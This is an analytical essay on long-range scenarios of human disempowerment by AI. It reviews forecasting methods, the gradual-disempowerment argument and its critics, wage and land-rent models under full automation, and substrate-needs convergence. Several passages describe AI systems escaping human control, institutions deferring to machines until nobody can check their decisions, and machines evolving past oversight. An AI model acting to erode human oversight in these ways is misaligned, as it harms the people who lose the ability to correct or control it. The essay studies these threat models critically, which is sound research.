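In backcasting, a scenario builder starts from an end state and works out what must have happened just before it, then what must have happened before that, until the chain reaches the present. Suppose the goal for 2100 is that people govern machine industry and half of all land is wild. Some institution would have to be able to enforce limits on industrial land use, perhaps by 2070. Countries would need to have agreed on those limits earlier, and before that someone would have to measure the land that machines use. That measurement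 is the first step, and a government could do it now.

Analysts can apply the same procedure to a disaster and look for points where someone could have stopped it. But an inventive writer can find a path to almost any ending, so finding one is weak evidence that the ending is likely. When a scenario spans fifty years, its intermediate steps also tend to rely on today's institutions, and its goal reflects what people want today, which may differ from what people will want in 2100.

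To build a dated narrative forecast, a writer works forward from current facts. They describe the next few months, treat that description as settled, and ask what would follow from it. Each step gets a date and, where possible, a number, as in *AI 2027*.

A scenario becomes less likely with each added step, because every step depends on those before it. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. A long narrative can still show how events might connect, but its ending deserves much less confidence than any single step. The writer must also invent the companies, technologies and conflicts of later decades, with less and less evidence to constrain them. Even *AI 2027* covers only about ten years.

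### What researchers do now

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The number of such papers rose from an average of two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 were mainly about AI. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people need or value. In ten papers, the aim was to anticipate threats. Non-experts helped write or judge the scenarios in 64% of the papers, and the scenarios in 20 papers came from workshops. Many of the papers concerned particular products, such as voice assistants for older people, so they offer limited guidance on writing about a planet several generations ahead. The review also covers only one computing library, so it leaves out long-range work in other fields.

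Only two of the 59 papers used scenarios written by language models. Use of AI among professional forecasters and planners seems to have grown quickly. In a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts, 63% used AI to develop scenarios, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*.

### Scenarios made with AI

The most ambitious of the new experiments replaces a whole expert panel with a language model. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts in a cross-impact analysis of Germany's energy transition to 2050. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too soon. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow more than 14 million combinations.

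It also gave a confidence level for every score. A program then ran the analysis 10,000 times in five-year steps, varying the low-confidence scores most and widening the variation for later years. Ten simulated stakeholders, including "Industry" and "Civil Society", compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. A third simulated panel turned that pathway into numbers for energy models.

The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the stated reason for any score. This partly answers Kosow's complaint about hidden assumptions, although the stated reason may not be what produced the score. Five characters played by one model are also likely to share its mistakes. Ross and Ross, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, note that several models could play the experts instead. They also acknowledge that their method looks for stable combinations and does not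 explicitly model a break in which the system itself changes. This limit matters more for the distant future. Machines replacing people as workers, customers and voters would be such a break.

Language models may also produce too little variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human stories from an online writing forum with stories that models wrote from the same prompts. The models' stories resembled one another much more than the human stories did, especially when the same model wrote them all. The experiment used fiction, but the finding is worrying for scenario work because a set of futures is useful only if they differ.

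In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, workers rated 450 model-written scenarios an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A language model's ratings of all 8,356 scenarios in the study averaged 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. Familiarity may be a good sign in a scenario about a risk that could arise at work next year, but a scenario of the year 2100 that feels thoroughly familiar is probably missing something.

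AI can also assist a human group without replacing it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. AI help improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but did little for assessments of a system that allocates donated kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. Participants used the AI less while thinking up ideas than later, when grouping them and deciding what to do. They also preferred to ask for help themselves.

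*Polyscene* generates scenarios with a logic program instead of having a language model write them. An analyst specifies the actors, the possible events and the rules they must obey, and the program finds every outcome it can reach within a set number of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues started it from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. It produced eight narratives, with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries, including all three pairs that were at war by January 2026. In a test on shipping, the program found the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers published the tests after these events, so hindsight may have influenced the rules. The program is also limited to the kinds of event that the analyst has listed.

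## How could people lose influence if no AI seizes power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI rebels. In this scenario, employers, governments and audiences replace workers, officials, soldiers, artists and companions one role at a time because machines are better or cheaper. A machine-learning conference published a version of the paper later that year as *Position*.

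### Why institutions serve people today

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People control them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. People also influence them implicitly, because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. A government that let its population starve would lose its taxpayers and its army. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

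If machines supply the labour and thought, people lose the implicit influence they had from supplying it. The explicit controls then weaken too, because they partly depend on that influence. A boycott hurts a company only if the company needs human customers, and an election removes a government only if officials and police obey the winner. AI would also help institutions act on existing bad incentives more effectively. For example, a company that profits from keeping people hooked on its app could become much better at hooking them.

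Being needed gives people influence mainly when they can refuse to work, fight or pay. Slave economies depended heavily on human labour and treated the labourers appallingly. Modern welfare states support many people who cannot work, but those people live among relatives and fellow voters whose cooperation the state still needs. Their treatment is therefore weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's cooperation matters.

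### A state that can manage without its citizens

The loss of influence starts in the economy. As wages shrink, governments have to raise their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. This already happens in a mild form in some oil-rich states, where rulers have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needed its people to staff the ministries, the schools and the army. Its history shows that democracy can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, but a state that no longer needed its citizens for anything would be a harder test.

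Soldiers are another check on the state. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them not to. Officials can obstruct an unlawful order, leak it or resign, but they lose that power when software does their work.

The resulting state might be efficient and even generous. Citizens could go on voting while machines drafted, applied and enforced laws too complex for any voter to follow. A few leaders might gain power at first, but like everyone else they would face pressure to defer to the machines, because a leader who insisted on understanding every decision would act more slowly than a rival who didn't.

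### Ideas that no longer need people

Culture here includes beliefs, customs, stories and norms. An idea lasts only if people remember it and pass it on. Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that ruins its followers tends not to last, because too few people are left to pass it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out.

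Once AI systems can write, recommend, read and act on stories and arguments, ideas can spread among them with no person involved. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns that culture is becoming able to replicate on its own and may drift in anti-human directions. People would also get more of their culture from machines. If millions of people took their political opinions from AI companions, whoever shaped those companions could make it harder for these people to organise.

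The claim about culture spreading among machines is more speculative than the claims about the state. Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, and companies can retrain them or filter the text they are given. An idea that circulated only among machines would do little harm unless it changed how they used money, land or weapons. Machine culture therefore threatens people mainly where machines already have economic or political power.

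### Why one system may not rescue another

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit compares the expectation that some other institution will step in to a shell game, in which the pea always seems to be under another cup. States can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and customers can punish bad employers. He accepts that each answer is reasonable by itself, but he argues that all three systems come to rely less on people at the same time, and that every rescue puts more strain on the system that has to carry it out.

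| System | Whom it needs now | How its failure weakens the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and customers | Companies spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion |
| State | Taxpayers, soldiers and officials | The government stops protecting people's incomes and open debate |
| Culture | People who hold ideas and pass them on | People can no longer agree on what to demand from companies or governments |

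These links can also work in people's favour. A public that controls its government can tax machine companies and protect open debate, which helps it to stay in control. Because the links can work either way, Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on a force that pushes all three systems in the same direction. In their account, that force is the replacement of people by machines. If replacement stopped in one system, for example because the law reserved certain government posts for people, that system might still support the other two.

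Kulveit and colleagues also say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. An AI that faithfully served a company would help it to replace workers and lobby governments. Honest warnings from loyal AI advisers would make it harder for people to drift into disempowerment unawares, but would not remove the pressure to compete. Suppose two companies have equally honest advisers. One keeps people checking every important decision, while the other doesn't and grows faster. Both advisers might warn that everyone will eventually lose control, but also that a company that held back alone would only fail sooner. Duvenaud similarly says that "business as usual" competition would create a race to the bottom even if each person's AI were perfectly aligned with them.

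Wiblin asks whether people would become poorer if they owned the machines and received the profits. Ownership protects people only as long as a state enforces their property rights, so it cannot replace influence over the state. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the overall argument, but all the known options for solving the problem seem horrible to him.

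### A slow decline with a sudden end

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without any single event that makes recovery impossible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis that does include such an event. Many smaller harms from AI could weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response.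 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this account, the damage from a shock depends on how much earlier losses have weakened a society. A society with trusted institutions might withstand a cyberattack that would seriously harm one without them. Each earlier loss can look bearable because its harm appears only when something else goes wrong. This can also happen with less capable AI than gradual disempowerment requires.

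Kasirzadeh is less convincing about whether the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic spread disruption quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years. A lasting collapse would also cripple the machines, since datacentres need power grids too. Her scenario could leave people fewer and poorer, but it does not explain how machine industry would come to occupy the planet.

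### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out society's reaction. His main objection is that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that reinforces a change, and none that counteracts it, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He sees this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

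He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, and that their beliefs can have large effects. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise change the course of AI before it has done much harm.

Jedlička expects such fears to produce organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike, partly to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. He imagines a clash between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, and a movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. People attached to their AI companions could side with the loyalists, and people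 who resent machines that watch or direct them could join the movement.

He also doubts that AI would spread evenly. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Early choices can also last, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railways over track width. Jedlička therefore expects many branching paths instead of the "global and permanent" loss described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

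From these points he develops the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI or a runaway increase in machine intelligence. A social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation that this threshold is near. By definition, it goes beyond protest and is strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. It could therefore prevent the technological singularity, making the prediction that prompted it false. The warnings could also fail, and the technology could arrive anyway.

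Jedlička does not say how strong a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so historians might recognise one afterwards, but it would be hard to test for in advance. Expectation can also have the opposite effect, because a government that believes AGI is close may hurry to build it before a rival does.

### How much of the critique survives

The scenarios include some counteracting feedback, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Her path to collapse includes temporary recoveries, and she mentions counteracting feedback that eventually fails to contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public, and that those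 who resisted replacing people would eventually lose out to those who didn't. They wrote this 19 months before Jedlička's paper, but he still has to rebut it for his critique to hold.

The effect of competition depends on what happens to those who fall behind. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 10%. After 25 years the second economy is more than six times as large. The cautious country might still be safe, since many small countries live safely beside much larger ones, and alliances or nuclear weapons might protect it. But competition would end its restraint if rivals could conquer it, buy up its assets or persuade its citizens to follow their example. An agreement among the most powerful countries could relieve much of this pressure. Jedlička's point about uneven adoption therefore holds if cautious countries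 can defend themselves or reach such an agreement.

People might also notice the danger and still fail to act. Sahoo's (2026) workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen. AI systems that compete for attention promote vivid emergencies over slow dangers. Governments move money and experts from prevention to the latest crisis, and delegate more decisions to AI because it is faster. The remaining experts leave or get out of practice, until nobody can properly check the AI systems' decisions. Meanwhile, the systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier. This adds a mechanism to those in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since a government could know about the problem and still lose the expertise it needs to respond.

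Sahoo turns this into a model of human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI recommends. If C is capacity in year t, the rule is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Here D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and U is 1 in years when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If institutions delegate every decision and never use their capacity, it falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away. Other values of δ and α give a range of 8 to 50 years, from which Sahoo concludes that only the timing is in doubt.

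But Sahoo assumes in the equation that capacity can never rise, so changing the two rates tests only how fast it declines, not whether it does.

A fairer test includes recovery. Suppose institutions also rebuild capacity each year by gC(1 − C), where C is capacity on a scale from 0 to 1 and g measures how vigorously people train experts, protest and take decisions back. Under full delegation and disuse, capacity settles at 1 − 0.17/g if g is above 0.17, so people keep half their capacity when g is 0.34. If g is 0.17 or less, capacity still sinks towards zero, even though people resist throughout. Jedlička is right that leaving out pushback can determine the outcome, but including it leads to a better one only if the pushback is strong enough, and neither he nor the defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument have estimated its strength.

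Sahoo's historical evidence does not support the model. The paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. If $150 billion were 86% of the total, the government would have spent about $175 billion in 2007, but it spent more than $2.7 trillion. The percentages must be wrong or refer to something else. The fall in prevention spending also began before modern AI, so it could not show what AI does to institutions. Some of the proposed remedies make sense without the model, including prevention budgets that cannot be diverted to emergencies and a rule that people must deliberate on certain major decisions. Both would help to keep g high.

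People's ability to resist will also probably shrink as machines replace them. Jedlička acknowledges that nineteenth-century machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact. The writers who went on strike in 2023 did win limits on AI, but they could stop productions because studios still needed scripts from people. Once machines can do a job well enough, the people who used to do it have much less to withhold. The same applies to soldiers and taxpayers.

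The social singularity is a more serious challenge to gradual disempowerment than a late revolt would be, because a public that acted on the mere expectation of AGI would act while its labour, taxes and votes still counted. Jedlička doesn't claim that this will happen in time. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, people might have little bargaining power left.

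## Could people be priced out of land, energy and food?

People who had lost their influence could still live comfortably if they could afford what they needed. But full automation could drive down their wages. It could also raise food prices by giving machine industry a profitable use for farmland and energy.

### Wages under full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so the economy needs all of them.

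In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. Eventually the remaining tasks can't employ everyone, and some workers must compete with machines. Because the model treats workers as interchangeable, everyone's wage then drops to what a machine earns for the same work. Investment delays this drop, since more machines increase demand for the work only people can do. With Korinek and Suh's starting values and no new investment, the drop would come when machines could do 82% of tasks.

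In their baseline simulation, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated. The starting values imply that wages fall by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 to 0.50 in the model's units, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has made workers scarce again.

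That recovery cannot last once the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. Investment then brings diminishing returns, and automation eventually outpaces it, even if some human tasks take very long to automate. Wages fall to the lowest return at which anyone would still invest in machines. This version has no technological progress apart from automation, so it ignores the possibility that better methods would produce more from the same land. Korinek and Suh also find that a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

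Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion. He assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually take part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy. People may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, because computers have more valuable uses. A person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. That cost stops rising while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends to zero. For example, if replacing all human work took 1% of the world's computing power, labour's share could be at most about 1%. If computing power then grew a hundredfold, labour's share could be at most about 0.01%.

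However, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. If their work were worth more there than outside, an efficient economy would already have moved them there.

Restrepo's proof assumes that workers need only their own skills. A real zone would also need land, energy and tools, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument does not hold if other finite resources matter. This also explains much of the difference between the two models. Korinek and Suh's workers at first earn a premium because machines need human partners, and they lose it once machines no longer need them. Their final wage of 0.50 is what they would earn in that model without machines.

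Restrepo thinks the scope for losses is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even without this expansion, wages and land rents combined would rise. A worker who owns land would benefit from that, but a tenant would benefit only by receiving a share of the land rents.

### What comparative advantage leaves open

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post by Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, explains why people may keep some jobs even if machines become better than them at everything. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce either $2,000 worth of engineering or a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the computing power for medicine instead of engineering would lose $1,000, so the human gets the medical job. People have a comparative advantage in whatever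 work they give up least to do, and everyone has one in something.

This principle explains who does which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will buy enough food. In Smith's example, the doctor has work because computing power is scarce. That scarcity doesn't harm people, because they don't need computing power to live. But people and machines both need land and energy. If a hectare can support machines that earn its owner $40,000 a year, anyone who wants to grow food there would have to pay about as much. Smith accepts that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford to eat. He thinks the high cost of making chips may limit AI before that happens.

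Low pay would not correct itself. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that when wages fell below subsistence in a preindustrial economy, workers died, and the resulting labour shortage raised wages again. If machines can replace the missing workers, there is no shortage, and wages can fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

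The essay's argument depends on whether technology improves fast enough to offset scarcity. If landowners receive a constant 10% of all income, wages fall by about 7% each time the economy doubles both its capital and its workforce of people and machines. Ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, would halve wages. To keep wages steady, technology would only have to double the economy's productivity over the same period. Land could be a tighter constraint than this if machine industry could not easily economise on it, because landowners' share of income would then rise.

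The essay argues that scarcity must eventually outweigh innovation, because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but not to expect it to stop this century. The essay still guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. The earlier date depends more on a separate worry, that AGI systems could multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they work with.

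### Two bidders for one hectare

Solar panels that average 10 watts per square metre over day and night produce about 876 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year from one hectare. A farmer might harvest five tonnes of grain from the same land. Suppose, in round numbers, that grain sells for $200 a tonne and costs $140 a tonne to grow, apart from rent. Power sells for $50 per MWh, and building and running the panels costs $45 per MWh.

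The hectare then yields $43,800 worth of power or $1,000 worth of grain. That 44-fold gap exaggerates the solar company's advantage, because panels cost far more than seed and fertiliser. After other costs, the solar company can pay at most $4,380 in rent and the farmer $300. The farmer would still be outbid unless the price of power fell to $45.34, only 34 cents more than it costs to produce.

Solar panels have not covered the world's farmland because demand for power is small compared with what the land could supply. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the density assumed here, panels could produce that much on about 34 million hectares, or about 2% of the world's cropland. Each new solar farm also lowers the price of power, especially around midday, until building another is no longer worthwhile. Developers can also build on roofs, deserts and poor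 pasture. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres (about 160 hectares) of pasture in Montana. As long as such land is plentiful, competition keeps the price of power close to the cost of the panels, and solar companies have little reason to pay high rents for good farmland.

This could change if machine industry grew until the cheap sites ran out. Power might then sell for well above the cost of panels, and landowners could charge the difference as rent. Farmers would have to match that rent, so grain would become more expensive. The table shows by how much, using the same assumed costs. An adult who got all their calories from grain would need about 250 kilograms a year.

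| Price of power above panel cost, per MWh | Rent per hectare | Grain price per tonne | One adult's grain for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.34 | $300 | $200 | $50 |
| $5 | $4,380 | $1,016 | $254 |
| $20 | $17,520 | $3,644 | $911 |
| $50 | $43,800 | $8,900 | $2,225 |

Someone with an ordinary income in a rich country could afford the grain in every row, but a person living on $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, would have almost nothing left after buying it in the third row and could not buy enough to eat in the fourth. People in rich countries would face the same danger only if their incomes also collapsed. Other sources of power, such as nuclear reactors, would also limit how far rents could rise, because machine industry would switch to them when solar became too expensive.

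Cheap machine-made goods would not necessarily raise land prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who divide their spending among automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls. If low prices lead people to buy so many of these goods that they spend more on them in total, rents fall. Song used AI extensively to write the paper, and its proofs have not yet had a final manual check, though this result follows from the assumptions in a few lines. The model also leaves out bids for land from automated industry, such as a solar company's, because it assumes that this industry uses no land.

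### Owning a share

High rents are also income for landowners. In the example, a twentieth of a hectare grows enough grain for one adult. A person who owned that much land could eat the crop, or rent out the land and buy grain with the proceeds.

Many people own nothing that would protect them this way. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, neither of which machine industry needs.

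Ownership would also tend to become more concentrated over generations. Today, when rich people invest more, workers become scarcer relative to capital, which raises wages, lowers returns on capital and so limits inequality. Full automation would remove that check, and small differences in saving or returns would compound. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one grew by 5% a year and the other by 7%, the second would be 6.6 times as large after a century. A family that spent all its returns would keep its capital but could afford less and less land if land prices rose with the economy.

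Private ownership would protect people for generations only if almost everyone started with a stake in assets that gained from automation, and each generation reinvested part of the income and avoided losing the rest to debt or fraud. One careless generation could leave its descendants with no capital and no useful wage. A public fund that paid everyone a dividend but didn't let them sell their share would remove that risk, though a government could still raid it. Poor countries would have less to put into such a fund. They could no longer catch up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, so their incomes would depend largely on the capital they already had.

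### Taxing the gains

Governments could also tax the owners and share the proceeds. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) favours a tax-funded basic income if all national income ends up going to the owners of capital. Such payments would have to keep up with the price of food. A fixed $1,000 would buy one adult's grain for 20 years in the first row of the table, but for less than six months in the last.

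The government would also need something to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain how governments could lose their main sources of revenue one after another. Taxes on wages would raise little once labour's share of income was small. Taxes on consumption could replace them as long as people consumed most of what the economy produced. If autonomous AI systems then absorbed most of the output, governments would have to tax the machines' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Capital that would otherwise grow by 10% a year could still grow by roughly 6%, and the revenue would grow with it.

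Land is easier to tax, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the last row of the table, rent on the land that grows one adult's grain makes up $2,190 of the $2,225 annual grain bill. If the government collected all the rent and divided it equally among the people who ate the grain, they would get back almost all the extra money they had paid because of the higher price.

Each new government would have to maintain the arrangement, even though citizens would have less power to insist on it once the government no longer needed them. Owners could also move capital to countries with lower taxes, which is why Trammell argues for a global tax. They could not move land, so one country could tax it on its own.

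### Keeping land off the market

Zoning could protect food supplies without giving anyone money. If the law banned solar farms and datacentres from certain farmland, farmers would bid only against one another for it. Smith wants legal limits on the land and energy that datacentres can use, and he expects most governments to act before people die because of AI's demand for energy.

Zoning could also save forests and wetlands. Raising people's incomes might not save them, because wild animals cannot bid for land and a well-fed public might still choose to sell the animals' habitat to a solar company.

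Pressure to relax the rules would grow as rents rose. In the last row of the table, the owner of a protected hectare would give up about $43,500 a year by growing grain. Owners of a million such hectares would together give up $43.5 billion a year, so they would have good reason to lobby for exemptions, and a government short of revenue might agree. Public ownership would remove the private owners' motive but not the government's. A constitutional ban would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law, but it would protect land in only one country. Countries that import much of their food would also need the exporting countries to protect their farmland.

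## Would machines make the Earth unfit for life?

Legal limits on industrial land use protect farms and forests only while somebody can enforce them. Without enforcement, machine industry could ruin the biosphere even if no person or machine intended it, because hardware doesn't need most of what keeps organisms alive. A few writers argue that evolution among machines would make this outcome certain.

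### What hardware can do without

| | Organisms | Hardware | What machine industry would still want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Most animals and plants die if their tissues stay above about 50°C | Many industrial chips work at 85°C, and some car chips at 125°C | Cool surroundings, because heat makes chips and solar panels less efficient |
| Water | All organisms need it | Damp corrodes metal and can short circuits | Very pure water for making chips, and water for cooling |
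| Oxygen | Animals and plants need it | Most machines run without it and would rust less | Oxygen for making steel and burning fuel |
| Toxins | Lead, arsenic and many solvents are poisonous | Most poisons have no effect | Clean air in chip factories, because dust and some gases ruin chips |
| Soil | Most land plants need it, and so do the animals that eat them | Hardware has no use for it | Ground to build on, and minerals |

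Hardware tolerates a wide range of conditions but doesn't need extreme ones. A chip that works at 85°C also works at 20°C, and wastes less power at the lower temperature. Machines would gain little by heating the planet, and James Lovelock thought they would try to keep it cool. Oxygen and damp corrode metal, but protecting it with paint and sealed cases would be much easier than changing the atmosphere.

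Neglect is a more realistic danger. A machine-run factory that poisons a river loses nothing unless it uses the water. Human-run factories poison rivers too, but their owners, workers and neighbours need clean water, so they have a reason to object.

### Evolution towards a planet for machines

Substrate-needs convergence is the argument that self-sufficient machines would evolve towards making the Earth suit hardware, which would kill organic life. A substrate is the physical material that a system runs on, such as silicon or living cells. Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained it to a wider audience. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts, limits the claim to machine systems that can supply all their own needs and last a long time. According to the theory, such a system could never be compatible with biological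 life, so the only safe course is not to build AGI.

1. Self-sufficient machines must keep making replacement parts and copying software, and both the parts and the software vary.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help those variants last or multiply, so they become more common.
3. No control system, including the machines' own, can predict, detect and correct all these effects.
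4. The surroundings that favour hardware lie outside what organisms can bear, so the effects build up until organic life dies out.

Machines could make the Earth unfit for life without planning to. For example, one of two cooling pump designs might leak a chemical that kills algae, so its filters clog less often and it lasts longer. The maintenance software then orders more of those pumps, and the lake dies although nobody decided to poison it. A critic of Ellen's post *The Control Problem* asks why robots would turn the Earth into one big foundry when they have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replies that this objection is about what robots decide, while his argument is about effects they mostly don't intend.

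### Does selection work on exact copies?

Computers copy software far more accurately than organisms copy genes. If a disk misreads one bit in 10¹⁵, about one in 125 copies of a one-terabyte AI model (eight trillion bits) would contain an error. But a 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, would miss only about one in 10⁷⁷ random errors. Even a million copies a second for a billion years would almost certainly produce no undetected errors.

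Random copying errors are therefore unlikely to drive machine evolution. Supporters of the theory accept much of this in the comments on Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* They agree that computers correct single-bit errors very reliably, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software does not constantly change. But a learning machine deliberately changes its own software. A checksum can confirm that a copy matches the original, but it cannot show whether a deliberate change will have harmful side effects.

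*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) accounts for this difference by modelling AI evolution as a directed walk through possible programs, in which systems design their successors, rather than as a series of random mutations. Hardware can vary too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine. Damage to the parts that do the copying leaves the machine's offspring sterile, but its descendants can inherit changes to any extra parts. A pump is an extra part because a new design need not stop the factory from making more pumps.

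Selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* reports simulated populations that evolve although their members never reproduce. Machines that outlast others without reproducing could therefore become more common. The first two steps of the argument are sound for machines that redesign and replace themselves, but they don't show that selection would outweigh the machines' own choices about which designs to build.

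### Does control have to be perfect?

The argument depends most on its claim about control. In Petillo's version, holding evolution back would take more control than any system could have. His post does not prove this, and he takes no position on whether the whole argument is true. One commenter objects that small errors need not build up into a disaster, since engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, partly by adding backups, and a more intelligent machine should be better at this.

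A supporter answers with the example of Boeing. After two 737 Max airliners crashed, the company and its regulator tightened their controls, yet in January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off another Max in flight. Small lapses had combined in a way nobody had checked for. This shows that control is imperfect, but it isn't evidence that failures accumulate. The aircraft landed safely, regulators grounded similar planes for inspection, and the rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen by more than 90% since 1970.

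A better reply, from Petillo, is that people who damage the natural world eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to notice and stop. If an AI made the same mistake, it would survive while people died. This does distinguish machine industry from aviation, where pilots share the risk. The difference would matter less if the AI cared about people and monitored their health, because it would then have its own reason to correct the damage.

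Landry's version sets an even higher standard. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of his essay "No People as Pets", any barrier between machine and organic life would have to be perfect forever, because even a tiny, brief gap could let through a new kind of machine that would multiply until it had consumed all carbon-based life.

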